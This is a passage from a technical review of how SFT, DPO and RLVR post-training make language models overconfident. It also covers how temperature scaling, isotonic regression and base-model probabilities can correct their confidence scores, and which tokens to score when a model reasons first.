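| SFT | 258 | 92% | 2.82 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 621 | 88% | 2.15 | 3.5 |
| RLVR | 852 | 87% | 1.94 | 3.2 |

If all the uncertainty is in the first token, that token needs a probability of 0.88 for a 2.6-token answer to reach a geometric mean of 0.95, and 0.84 for a 3.3-token answer. This difference is probably too small to explain why confident errors quadrupled at the SFT stage. First-token entropy, which doesn't depend on answer length, also fell at every stage.

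In a second series, built on Mistral 7B, answer length can make the comparison misleading. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model's wrong answers were sentences averaging about 12 tokens, and their average probability was lower because a sentence can be worded in many ways. With the threshold at 0.80 instead of 0.95, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared with 1,341). After DPO, wrong answers averaged 41 tokens. Huang and colleagues again rely on first-token entropy, which fell from 3.15 in the base model to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. But the first token of a long answer is often a word such as "The", so low entropy may show only that the model always opens its sentences the same way. The Tülu series is better evidence because a three-token answer usually begins with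 the name itself.

### How much the chat format matters

Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. To test whether this format causes the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models a plain prompt instead, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt | Share of the increase that remains |
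|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |

The first three columns of figures count wrong answers given a probability of 0.95 or above. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, account for the vast majority of the increase. Their counts don't support this, because the plain prompt removed about half of the increase or more in every model. But the plain prompt still left 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base model made. The comparison isn't fully controlled either, because the base models' prompt also contained an instruction and two solved examples.

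If the chat format plays a large role, that would fit the view of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. They attribute part of the damage to conversation itself, because models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. The distinction between the effects of format and training makes little practical difference to someone using a chat interface, which always applies the format.

### Where in the network the certainty appears

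A language model processes text through a stack of layers and computes its logits from the last one. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final output step to earlier layers, to see which token each layer would rank highest. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the top two tokens had nearly equal logits until about layer 27. Over roughly the next three layers, the gap grew to more than 4, which makes the top token over 50 times as likely as the second.

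The late surge in confidence happened for confident right answers as well as confident errors, and in the base model as well as the post-trained one. When the base model was confidently wrong, its final choice of token settled at layer 27.9 on average, compared with 28.4 in the post-trained version. The surge is therefore how the network reaches high confidence in general, with or without post-training. Post-training changes how often a wrong answer goes through it. Huang and colleagues also found that entropy was already much lower at layer 16 in post-trained models, which suggests that some of the change comes well before the final layers.

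### A limit on the margin

Since DPO's loss never stops rewarding a wider margin, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on it. Their version replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and

M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V)

where H is the entropy of the starting model's first token and V is the size of the vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches M, widening the margin no longer lowers the loss, so the pair stops affecting training. The ceiling is lower when the starting model was unsure. For a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, it is 3.8 at zero entropy and 3.1 at an entropy of 2 nats.

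The post-trained Mistral 7B was trained further on 3,000 preference pairs, for up to ten passes. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes over the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | ECE, standard DPO | ECE, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
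| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

After eight passes, the model trained with the ceiling made 35% fewer confident errors than the one trained with standard DPO, and its accuracy was 47.6% instead of 43.8%. After one pass, it made only 2.4% fewer. Huang and colleagues describe the longer runs as stress tests, and the ceiling mainly prevents harm from training on the same pairs too many times. It removed few of the errors the model already made, and the model's ECE still rose with every extra pass. The ceiling may help more when used from the start of preference training, but a developer who applies it to a finished chat model shouldn't expect much improvement.

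The same experiments support the reward formula's prediction about β. After one pass of standard DPO, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 increased confident errors from 1,595 to 1,701.

### Which stage does the harm

Researchers disagree about whether SFT or the preference training after it harms calibration more. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) blamed SFT in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open base model, and measured its calibration on single tokens: the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the letter of a multiple-choice answer. SFT generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data worsened it further in nearly every experiment. RLHF after SFT caused no significant additional harm.

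Training on Alpaca, a set of examples that GPT-3 had generated from 175 starting tasks, harmed calibration more than training on an equal number of conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's examples are too alike. On multiple-choice questions, the first pass over the volunteers' conversations improved calibration, but later passes made it worse. The harm was slight when they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

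This pattern fits Błasiok and colleagues' explanation of why some image classifiers are overconfident. After three passes over about 11,000 similar examples, a low loss on those examples may no longer mean a low loss on new ones.

Zhu and colleagues' evidence that RLHF is harmless is much weaker. They used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computation, and their SFT results show that LoRA limits the damage. They also started from a model that SFT on Alpaca had already made worse. A strong penalty or small reward gaps could also explain their result, because under the reward formula either would leave the probabilities close to where they started.

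Nakkiran and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from three versions of Mistral 7B. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, because SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO doesn't. *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3 4B. SFT lowered the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable. The paper proposes another round of SFT after reinforcement learning to restore calibration.

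Huang and colleagues found that in the Tülu series, SFT raised the number of confident errors from 63 to 258, the largest relative increase, and DPO raised it to 621, the largest absolute increase. RLVR then added 231 more, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to training on human preferences.

| Study | Confidence measure | Effect of SFT | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Probability of a single token | Worse, especially after several passes | Little change from RLHF with LoRA |
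| Nakkiran and colleagues | Share of 50 samples with the most common meaning | Much better calibrated than after DPO | Badly miscalibrated after DPO |
| Huang and colleagues | Length-normalised probability and first-token entropy | More confident errors | More again after DPO and after RLVR |

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure confidence differently. In the earlier example, a model names Canberra in three wordings, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and Sydney with a probability of 0.35. If SFT taught it to reply with the bare name and changed nothing else, the probability of "Canberra" would rise from 0.30 to 0.65 and the entropy over its answers would fall from 1.34 to 0.65 nats, but its semantic confidence would stay at 0.65. Token measures therefore count a change in style as a gain in confidence, while Nakkiran and colleagues' measure is unaffected.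 This matters most for the Mistral models, for which Huang and colleagues tested closely related SFT and DPO versions and found that first-token entropy dropped sharply after SFT.

Style explains less in the Tülu series, because the base model already gave very short answers. The share of confident answers that were right also fell from 96% to 92% after SFT, and a change of wording alone shouldn't make confident answers less reliable. SFT therefore seems to do some real harm there, though less than the jump in confident errors suggests. The evidence that preference training does harm is stronger, because the damage from DPO appears in both the token probabilities and the shares of meanings. Applying the 50-sample test to each Tülu checkpoint would show how much of the change at the SFT stage is only in wording.

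## Whether altered probabilities can still tell right answers from wrong ones

Post-training makes a model's probabilities too high, but a developer can correct them as long as right answers still tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. For example, if training has only raised 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 0.99, a correction can lower them again. But no correction can separate right answers from wrong ones if training has given them all the same high probability.

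### A stretched scale and a lost ranking

Suppose a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.9 to ten answers, nine of which are right, and a probability of 0.6 to ten others, six of which are right. In the table, stretching multiplies the log-odds of every answer by 2.5, and flattening sets the probability of every answer to 0.97.

| Score | First ten answers | Other ten answers | ECE | AUROC |
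|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Stretched | 0.996 | 0.734 | 0.115 | 0.70 |
| Stretched, then corrected | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Flattened | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Flattened, then corrected | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both corrections bring the ECE to 0. After flattening, though, the best available correction gives every answer 0.75, the overall accuracy, so a user still can't tell which answers to check.

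The reward formula for RLHF suggests when each kind of damage occurs. If the reward gap between two answers favours the model's first choice by the same amount on every question, all the log-odds rise equally and the ranking of answers by probability stays the same. If the gap depends on something unrelated to correctness, such as how assertive an answer sounds, a doubtful answer can end up with a higher probability than a sound one.

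### Three ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T. A developer takes questions with known answers and picks the T that minimizes the average log loss on the correct options. An overconfident model needs a T above 1. With two options, for example, a T of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. Guo and colleagues found this the simplest and fastest of the methods they tested on image classifiers, and often the most effective.

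Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

where s is the score to be corrected. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as a logistic regression on the model's logits. The number a shrinks or stretches the scale and b shifts it. If s is the log-odds between two options, setting a to 1/T and b to 0 gives temperature scaling.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower confidence. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose five answers, in order of rising score, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The function can't give the second answer a confidence of 1 and the third 0, so it gives both 0.5, and the five confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the method to sorting answers into bins whose edges come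 from the data. Because the method is so flexible, it needs more examples than Platt scaling. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide to the scikit-learn software library, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 examples, but tends to overfit small sets.

A strictly increasing function keeps the scores in the same order, so Platt scaling with a positive coefficient a leaves the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can make two different scores equal, and the AUROC counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half a correct ordering. In the example with five answers, a tie replaces a wrong ordering and raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92, but on new answers a tie can also replace a correct ordering and lower it.

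Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question, but with more than two options it can change how questions rank by the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, and those of a second question 0.55, 0.43, 0.01 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2.5, the top options get 0.37 and 0.43, so the model looks more confident on the second question instead of the first. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC somewhat, though the method isn't designed to improve it.

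### Evidence that the ranking survives

Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. Since the same temperature worked on all three, training must have sharpened the probabilities by about the same amount on each. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't undo.

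Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested ranking much more broadly. They gave 14 chat models 21,407 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, each with two wordings of the prompt, and recorded the probability of the letter the model chose. Most were clearly overconfident. The table shows eight of the 14, all since superseded.

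| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 0.71 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Yi 34B | 69% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

More accurate models generally had higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83 across all 14 models, but accuracy had no clear relation to calibration error. The average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.72 on four datasets, including TruthfulQA. It was only 0.58 on WinoGrande, where the model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

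Even a rough ranking of answers by probability can be useful. Plaut and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. They used just 20 graded questions to choose the probability below which the model should abstain. Abstaining below that threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions from 1.7 to 27.0 and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5.

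Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. The AUROCs show that some information remains, but the study did not include the base models, so we can't tell how much fine-tuning removed. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, yet their AUROCs differ by 0.16, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Differences in post-training may explain part of that gap.

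### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the format

Some of the change in a letter's probability is harmless. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, split the probability of a reply into two factors:

p(reply | question) = p(reply | question, format) × p(format | question)

Suppose a base model has a 0.2 chance of opening its reply with a bracket, as in "(B)", and then a 0.7 chance of writing "B". The probability of the whole reply is 0.14. If training only teaches the model to always open with a bracket, that probability rises to 0.7, which is the model's original confidence in B. If training also raises the 0.7 to 0.95 without making the model more accurate, the model becomes overconfident.

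He and colleagues tested this by training Llama 7B on the trivial task of picking the option that matched a given word. When the training covered only the format, the model's accuracy and calibration on MMLU exam questions stayed close to those of the base model with solved examples in its prompt. Training on the choice of letter made the model overconfident on MMLU, most of all with DPO, even though the task was unrelated to the exam questions.

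Changing the prompt doesn't undo the loss of calibration from post-training. Including five solved examples in the prompt calibrated the base models that He and colleagues tested but made little difference to the post-trained ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the average ECE of six models on MMLU by 13.1 percentage points and the chat format added only 2.7 more.

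A fixed temperature of 2.5 worked fairly well for Llama 2 Chat 70B, but He and colleagues found that the best temperature can differ greatly between tasks. If a probability of 0.97 was raised from 0.9 on trivia and from 0.6 on logic puzzles, the ranking of answers may be intact within each task but wrong when the tasks are mixed. A developer can correct the ranking only by knowing which task each question belongs to.

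### Borrowing the base model's probabilities

Fitting a separate temperature for each task requires marked answers from each one. With only five per task, the measured accuracy can be far from the true accuracy, and He and colleagues found that ordinary temperature scaling sometimes made calibration worse. They instead chose the temperature that brought the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on the same questions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each question then provides a set of target probabilities instead of a single right or wrong mark. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved calibration on every task.

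Later methods need no marked answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the base model's confidence on unmarked multiple-choice questions to correct the post-trained model's confidence. *SupportCal* (2026) also fits one temperature against the base model, but weights the questions using signals from pretrained models.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to free answers. The post-trained model writes the answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives the answer's tokens. Unlike a temperature, this replaces the original score, so it could in principle restore a lost ranking. Another version avoids running both models by training a small add-on to translate the post-trained model's internal state into the base model's. The table gives ECEs on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set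 of questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Model and questions | Its own probabilities | Temperature fitted on marked answers | Base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| Olmo 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.130 | 0.316 |
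| Olmo 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.074 | 0.230 |

On TriviaQA, using the base model's probabilities worked almost as well as fitting a temperature to marked answers. When two sets of confidence scores both have a low ECE, any difference between their Brier scores mostly reflects how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. For Llama, the Brier score was 0.170 with the fitted temperature and 0.172 with the base model's probabilities. For Olmo 2, the scores were 0.194 and 0.195. The base model's probabilities were therefore no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that post-training had damaged the probabilities mostly by stretching their scale.

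On Natural Questions, the base model's probabilities were also far too high. This may be partly because they were averaged over all the tokens, and predictable tokens raise the average. Relying on the base model's probabilities works only if they are calibrated on the post-trained model's answers, and a developer can't check that without grading some of those answers.

### Errors that look like right answers

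The main evidence that altered probabilities no longer rank right answers above wrong ones comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that post-training multiplied the number of wrong answers with a probability of 0.95 or above. When they sampled ten new answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of these errors came back identically in Mistral 7B and 72% in Qwen3 8B. The correct answer appeared in only about 7% and 6% of cases, respectively.

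Much of this follows from how they chose the errors. A model tends to repeat an answer that it gives a high probability, especially at a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 1, the shares fell to 44% and 50%. The result shows that a user can't expose these errors by asking again, but it adds little beyond the errors' high probabilities.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and only 0.51 in post-trained ones. Taken alone, 0.51 would mean that semantic entropy did little better than chance after post-training. They do not specify in the main text which questions produced either figure, but they report very similar results for post-trained models in an appendix test of 500 wrong and 500 right answers, all with a probability of 0.95 or above. In that test, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535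 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen3 8B.

A set chosen this way leaves out every error the model was unsure about, which are the errors that sampling detects. The base models can't have been given the same test, because each made only 38 to 104 such errors in total. The scores of 0.78 and 0.51 therefore probably come from different kinds of questions, and the fall between them overstates the loss.

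Even among these confident answers, the probabilities still helped somewhat to tell right from wrong. Ranking the same 1,000 answers by length-normalised probability gave an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen3. The gain for a user is modest, though. Among all of Mistral's answers at 0.95 or above, discarding the least probable fifth raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%, and doing the same for Qwen3 raised it from 73.8% to 79.3%.

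The ranking looks better over all 22,267 questions. Huang and colleagues report how many right and wrong answers had probabilities above and below 0.95. From these counts, we can calculate the AUROC of a crude score that is 1 for probabilities of at least 0.95 and 0 for the rest. It ranges from 0.67 to 0.77 for the five post-trained models. The full probabilities should do better, because they also rank the answers within each of the two groups. These models' probabilities still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although the highest probabilities had become much less trustworthy.

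### The limits of test-time remedies

Huang and colleagues tested five ways to remove confident errors without changing the model's weights. They prompted the model to express doubt, had it review its own answer, sampled several answers, contrasted the outputs of different layers, and rejected answers with high entropy. None of these methods removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the confident right answers.

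The 8.3% depends heavily on the 97% requirement. A stricter entropy cutoff removed 42% of Mistral 7B's confident errors along with 16.5% of its right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it removed 60% of the confident errors and 33% of the right answers. Losing that many right answers might be acceptable in a hospital where staff can look up what was withheld, but perhaps not in a trivia app. The remedies can also fail badly. When asked to review its answers, one post-trained Llama model withdrew nearly all of them and kept only 1.9% of the right ones.

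Information about correctness also remains in the network's internal signals. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these signals in a Mistral 7B model that had been through ten passes of DPO. Near the final layer, the classifier separated confident right answers from confident errors with an AUROC of about 0.80. This method requires access to the network and thousands of marked answers, so it doesn't help someone who receives only logprobs.

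### What decides how much of the ranking is left

The format of the answer matters most. Nearly all the evidence that temperature scaling is enough to correct the probabilities comes from multiple-choice questions. In a free answer, length and wording also affect the probability, and the model can invent a name that would not be in any list of options. Results on TriviaQA show that a correction can still work on short free answers, but it generally needs examples of the same kind, marked right or wrong.

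How common the fact is also matters. Huang and colleagues measured the rank of the correct answer's first token when a model was confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, the median rank was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen3, so the right answer often still ranked near the top. On PopQA's more obscure questions, the median ranks were 42 and 16. For rare facts, the model often has no good alternative to its guess, and a high probability after post-training may reflect little more than a tendency to answer confidently.

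Further preference training can also make probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests on confident answers, the AUROC of the answer's probability fell from 0.61 to 0.56 after standard DPO. With their ceiling on the margin, it rose to 0.71. The drop fits Kadavath and colleagues' warning, and it means a temperature that corrected one version of a model may not correct the next.

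A developer can check whether a model's altered probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones by grading a few hundred answers from the intended use, including doubtful ones, and computing the probabilities' AUROC before fitting any correction. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, the developer can use the same answers to fit a temperature or Platt scaling. If it is close to 0.5, the developer needs a different score.

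## Which tokens to read when a model reasons before it answers

The probability of the final answer is least useful when a model writes out its reasoning first. By the time the model reaches the answer, its reasoning already points to one result, so the answer's tokens get probabilities close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Why the final answer looks certain

If x is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer, the logprobs of the answer tokens give p(a | x, r). The probability that the model gives this answer at all is a sum over every reasoning it could have written:

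p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Suppose a $100 jacket is reduced by 20% and then by a further 10%, and a model has only two ways of working out the price.

| Reasoning | Chance of writing it | Probability of "72" after it | Probability of "70" after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies one discount after the other | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Adds the discounts to get 30% | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model answers 72, the right price, with probability 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. But a user who receives the wrong answer, 70, will usually see a probability of 0.99 beside it. The model's uncertainty is about which of the two methods to use, so it shows up in the probabilities of the tokens where the reasoning splits between them.

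Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models from 2024 or earlier answer the MMLU exam questions twice, once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.28, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.13 to 0.11 as its accuracy improved. On questions where a model chose the same letter both times, so that its accuracy could not change, ECE rose in all seven models.

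The answer's probability may still carry a little information. In one example, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave that option's letter a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning.

Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the model weights the same, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the answer's logprob. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient on this logprob was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. The negative coefficient applies only after the formula has accounted for the other five signals, including agreement between samples, so Althoubi goes a little too far in concluding that a more confident answer predicts an error once the model has reasoned.

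A simple remedy is to leave the answer out of the score. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) recommends this and notes that most reasoning models write a marker where the reasoning ends, which makes the text easy to split. But splitting there may still leave some of the answer's effect in the score, because *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that token confidence jumps where the final answer first appears, which can be well before the reasoning ends.

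### Right answers that win by a small margin

Sampling several complete responses and counting how often each answer appears estimates that answer's probability summed over the possible reasonings. Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence this way, with 50 samples per question. The base models they tested were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned first.

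The most common answer was nearly always right on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but often only a weak plurality of the samples gave it. If 30 of the 50 samples agree and the other 20 scatter over different numbers, the confidence is 0.6, even though the most common answer may be right on nearly all such questions. That confidence is too low for a user who takes the most common answer, but it is still informative for a user who draws a single sample, since that sample has a 60% chance of being the common, correct answer.

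Nakkiran and colleagues' theoretical argument for calibration applies only when a model can easily predict its own answers from the question alone. A model facing a hard problem usually can't predict its answer before reasoning, which is a reason to expect poor calibration in this setting.

The theory does not predict the direction of the error. Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, so no single adjustment would correct both errors.

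### The whole response or only the answer

Ma and colleagues tested which tokens to use when only one response is available. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters wrote out their working and a final number for problems from GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler word problems) and GSMHard (GSM8K problems with larger numbers). The table gives the ECEs on GSMHard. The answer score is the average of the answer tokens' probabilities, and the whole-response score is the response's length-normalised probability.

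| Model | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole response | P(True) | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.597 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.256 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

Qwen3 8B got 19.0% of the problems wrong, and its answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.190. Assigning every answer a confidence of 1 would give the same ECE, so the probabilities were practically useless as a measure of confidence.

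Ma and colleagues state that whole-response scores had lower ECEs than answer scores for every model and dataset, but their results contain two exceptions, both for the length-normalised probability on SVAMP. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.170 on the whole response and 0.169 on the answer, and Qwen3 8B had 0.033 on the whole response and 0.028 on the answer. The plain average over the whole response had a lower ECE than the answer scores for every model and dataset.

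Some of this advantage may be luck. For Llama 3.1 8B, the plain average over the whole response had an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, where the model was 82% accurate, and 0.457 on GSMHard. Both figures are consistent with an average token probability that stays near 0.8 however hard the problems are, which happens to match the accuracy on GSM8K. The average still contains some information about correctness, because its Brier score on GSM8K was 0.131, lower than the 0.145 for a constant equal to the accuracy. Ma and colleagues also found that the running average started out about the same for right and wrong responses, then rose for right ones and fell for wrong ones as small differences accumulated over the whole text.

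### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's internal values at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and runs the model several times, each time with a slightly different network. If the answer changes between runs, it is sensitive to which values are switched off.

Ma and colleagues let the model write its response normally, then ran it repeatedly over the same text with dropout on. For each answer token, they computed

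disagreement = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is entropy. The confidence is 1 minus the disagreement, with a minimum of 0, averaged over the answer tokens. Suppose one run gives "7" a probability of 0.99 and "9" a probability of 0.01, and a second run reverses them. The average distribution is even and has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each run's own entropy is 0.056. The disagreement is 0.637 and the confidence 0.363. If both runs had favoured "7", the disagreement would be 0 and the confidence 1. About five runs were enough for the measure to settle.

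The method had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but the comparison favours it because Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, using 100 marked answers, while the other scores in the table used none. Raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on the marked answers from GSM8K from 0.159 to 0.510. More dropout generally means more disagreement and lower confidence, so choosing the rate works partly like fitting a temperature.

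On GSMHard, assigning every Llama 3.1 8B answer a confidence of 0.35, the model's accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.228. Without further correction, all three of the model's confidence scores did worse, with Brier scores of 0.252 for the dropout score, 0.299 for the whole-response score and 0.606 for the answer score.

### What marked answers can fix

Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to marked answers, lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer score on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. Fifty marked answers were enough for a large improvement. Harder datasets need fewer examples because they contain more errors to learn from. At 35% accuracy, 50 answers include about 32 errors, compared with two at 96%.

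The corrected score still doesn't help much in deciding which answers to check. After temperature scaling, its Brier score was 0.219, barely better than the constant's 0.228. The correction mostly adjusted the score to match the model's overall accuracy on GSMHard.

This also explains why a correction fitted on one dataset or model often fails on another. When Ma and colleagues applied the isotonic correction fitted on GSMHard to the same model's answers on GSM8K, the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.355. A correction fitted to Qwen3 4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems to 0.624. Some transfers helped, but five of the twelve they tried with isotonic regression made calibration worse.

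### Looking for the weakest stretch

An average over thousands of tokens can hide the short passage where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore score local stretches. At each position they compute

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(token)

over the k most likely tokens. C is higher when the model is more certain, because the unlikely alternatives then have very negative logprobs. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while two equal probabilities give 0.69. They average C over windows of up to 2,048 tokens and score a response by its lowest window, by the lowest tenth of its windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens.

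The model answers each problem 512 times, and only the tenth of responses with the highest confidence scores are counted in a vote, each weighted by its score. The table shows accuracy on mathematics contests from 2025 when the score is computed from the last 2,048 tokens of each response.

| Model and contest | One response | Plain vote of 512 | Vote of the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
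| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, BRUMO | 75.6% | 86.7% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, BRUMO | 78.0% | 93.3% | 91.2% |

HMMT has 30 problems, so GPT-OSS 120B's four-point loss is about one problem, while DeepSeek 8B's gain is about four. The losses occur when a model is most confident in wrong reasoning, because filtering then keeps wrong answers and discards right ones. Fu, Wang and colleagues call this a key limitation.

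The gains come from discarding responses. When every response voted, weighted by average confidence, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the plain vote. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, with eight samples per problem, and none significantly improved on a plain majority vote.

A second version of the method saves computation by abandoning a response as soon as the confidence of one of its windows falls below a threshold. The method sets this threshold from 16 complete responses. It also stops sampling once the votes largely agree. On AIME, GPT-OSS 120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens this way, and its accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

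### Is the weakest stretch just a sign of length?

A longer response has more windows, so the confidence of its lowest window tends to be lower by chance alone. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, checked this on 8,000 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, 16 per problem. The AUROCs compare right and wrong responses to the same problem.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
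|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the lowest window did no better than guessing. Mallappa then tracked single responses as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the lowest window fell by an average of 0.74. Shuffling the tokens reduced the fall to 0.15. The model's confidence drifts slowly over long passages, so a longer text has more chances to include a low-confidence passage.

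This doesn't refute the contest results, which come from larger models and harder problems. Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong responses to compare, and most of the GSM8K responses were shorter than one window. But anyone proposing such a score should show that it beats counting tokens.

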